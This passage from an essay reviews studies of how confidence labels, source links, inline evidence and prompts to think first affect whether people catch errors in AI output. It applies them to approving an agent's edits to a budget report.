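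Reassuring labels may also lead readers to check less. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about ways to show a chatbot's confidence. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Readers of a change report could likewise read too much into a "verified" mark, as Solatorio warns.

In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that labels and sources had only a small effect on how people saw a chatbot, and no effect once people learned whether its answer was correct. This is less reassuring for change reports than for questions whose answers people can check quickly, because a user may not find out for months that a total has stopped updating.

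One PISTA user said that because they trusted the agent more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Another kept checking by hand and trusted the agent more as a result. Sabouri and colleagues emphasize the second pattern, but the first is more worrying, and a few interview comments can't show which is more common.

None of this shows that links do more harm than good. Ding and colleagues measured trust, but didn't test whether people accepted more false statements. Kambhamettu and colleagues did measure mistakes and found that links greatly reduced them, but their questions pushed people to check. The two results are compatible, since links seem to help people who look at the evidence and may reassure those who don't.

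Readers rarely click, which is a good reason to put the evidence where they will see it without clicking. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents a display that shows a claim with excerpts from the evidence and whether that evidence supports the claim. Readers' revisions of claims suggested that they had taken in more information with this display than with the baseline. Warren and colleagues also cite research in which people engaged more with sources that opened within the page than with ordinary links.

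This supports printing the old and new values beside each sentence, as in the budget report with anchors. But the advantage must shrink as the list grows, since people skip long lists as easily as they skip links.

A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give budget holders the same edited file with one of four reports: a plain description, a description with links, a description with the values printed beside it, or a full diff. Some reports would contain an error or omission. The researchers would first ask people only whether they approved the changes, to avoid prompting them to look for mistakes, and then ask what had changed.

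### Making people think before they approve

Another approach is to make people stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These are their results for picking the ingredient to replace:

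| | No AI | AI shown at once | Prompted to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

When people were prompted to think first, their share of correct answers on questions the AI got wrong more than tripled. People with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall scores were almost the same with and without the prompts, which implies that people who had to think first did slightly worse when the AI was right, presumably because they rejected some good suggestions.

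People tended to do worst on questions the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted most. The designs that made people think also seemed more complex to them. But people wanted to use these designs almost as much as the others (an average of 3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and the difference was not statistically significant, so users might tolerate an occasional interruption. On the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking clearly improved on the questions the AI got wrong.

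The version in which people answered first could also work for approving an agent's edits, although choosing an ingredient is quite a different task. Before showing the report, the product could ask the user which parts of the budget they expect to have changed. The budget holder would answer with the catering rates and the supplier names, and would then be more likely to notice marquee hire and the total in the list. The question would take a few seconds, but if it appeared after every small edit, most people would soon answer it without thinking.
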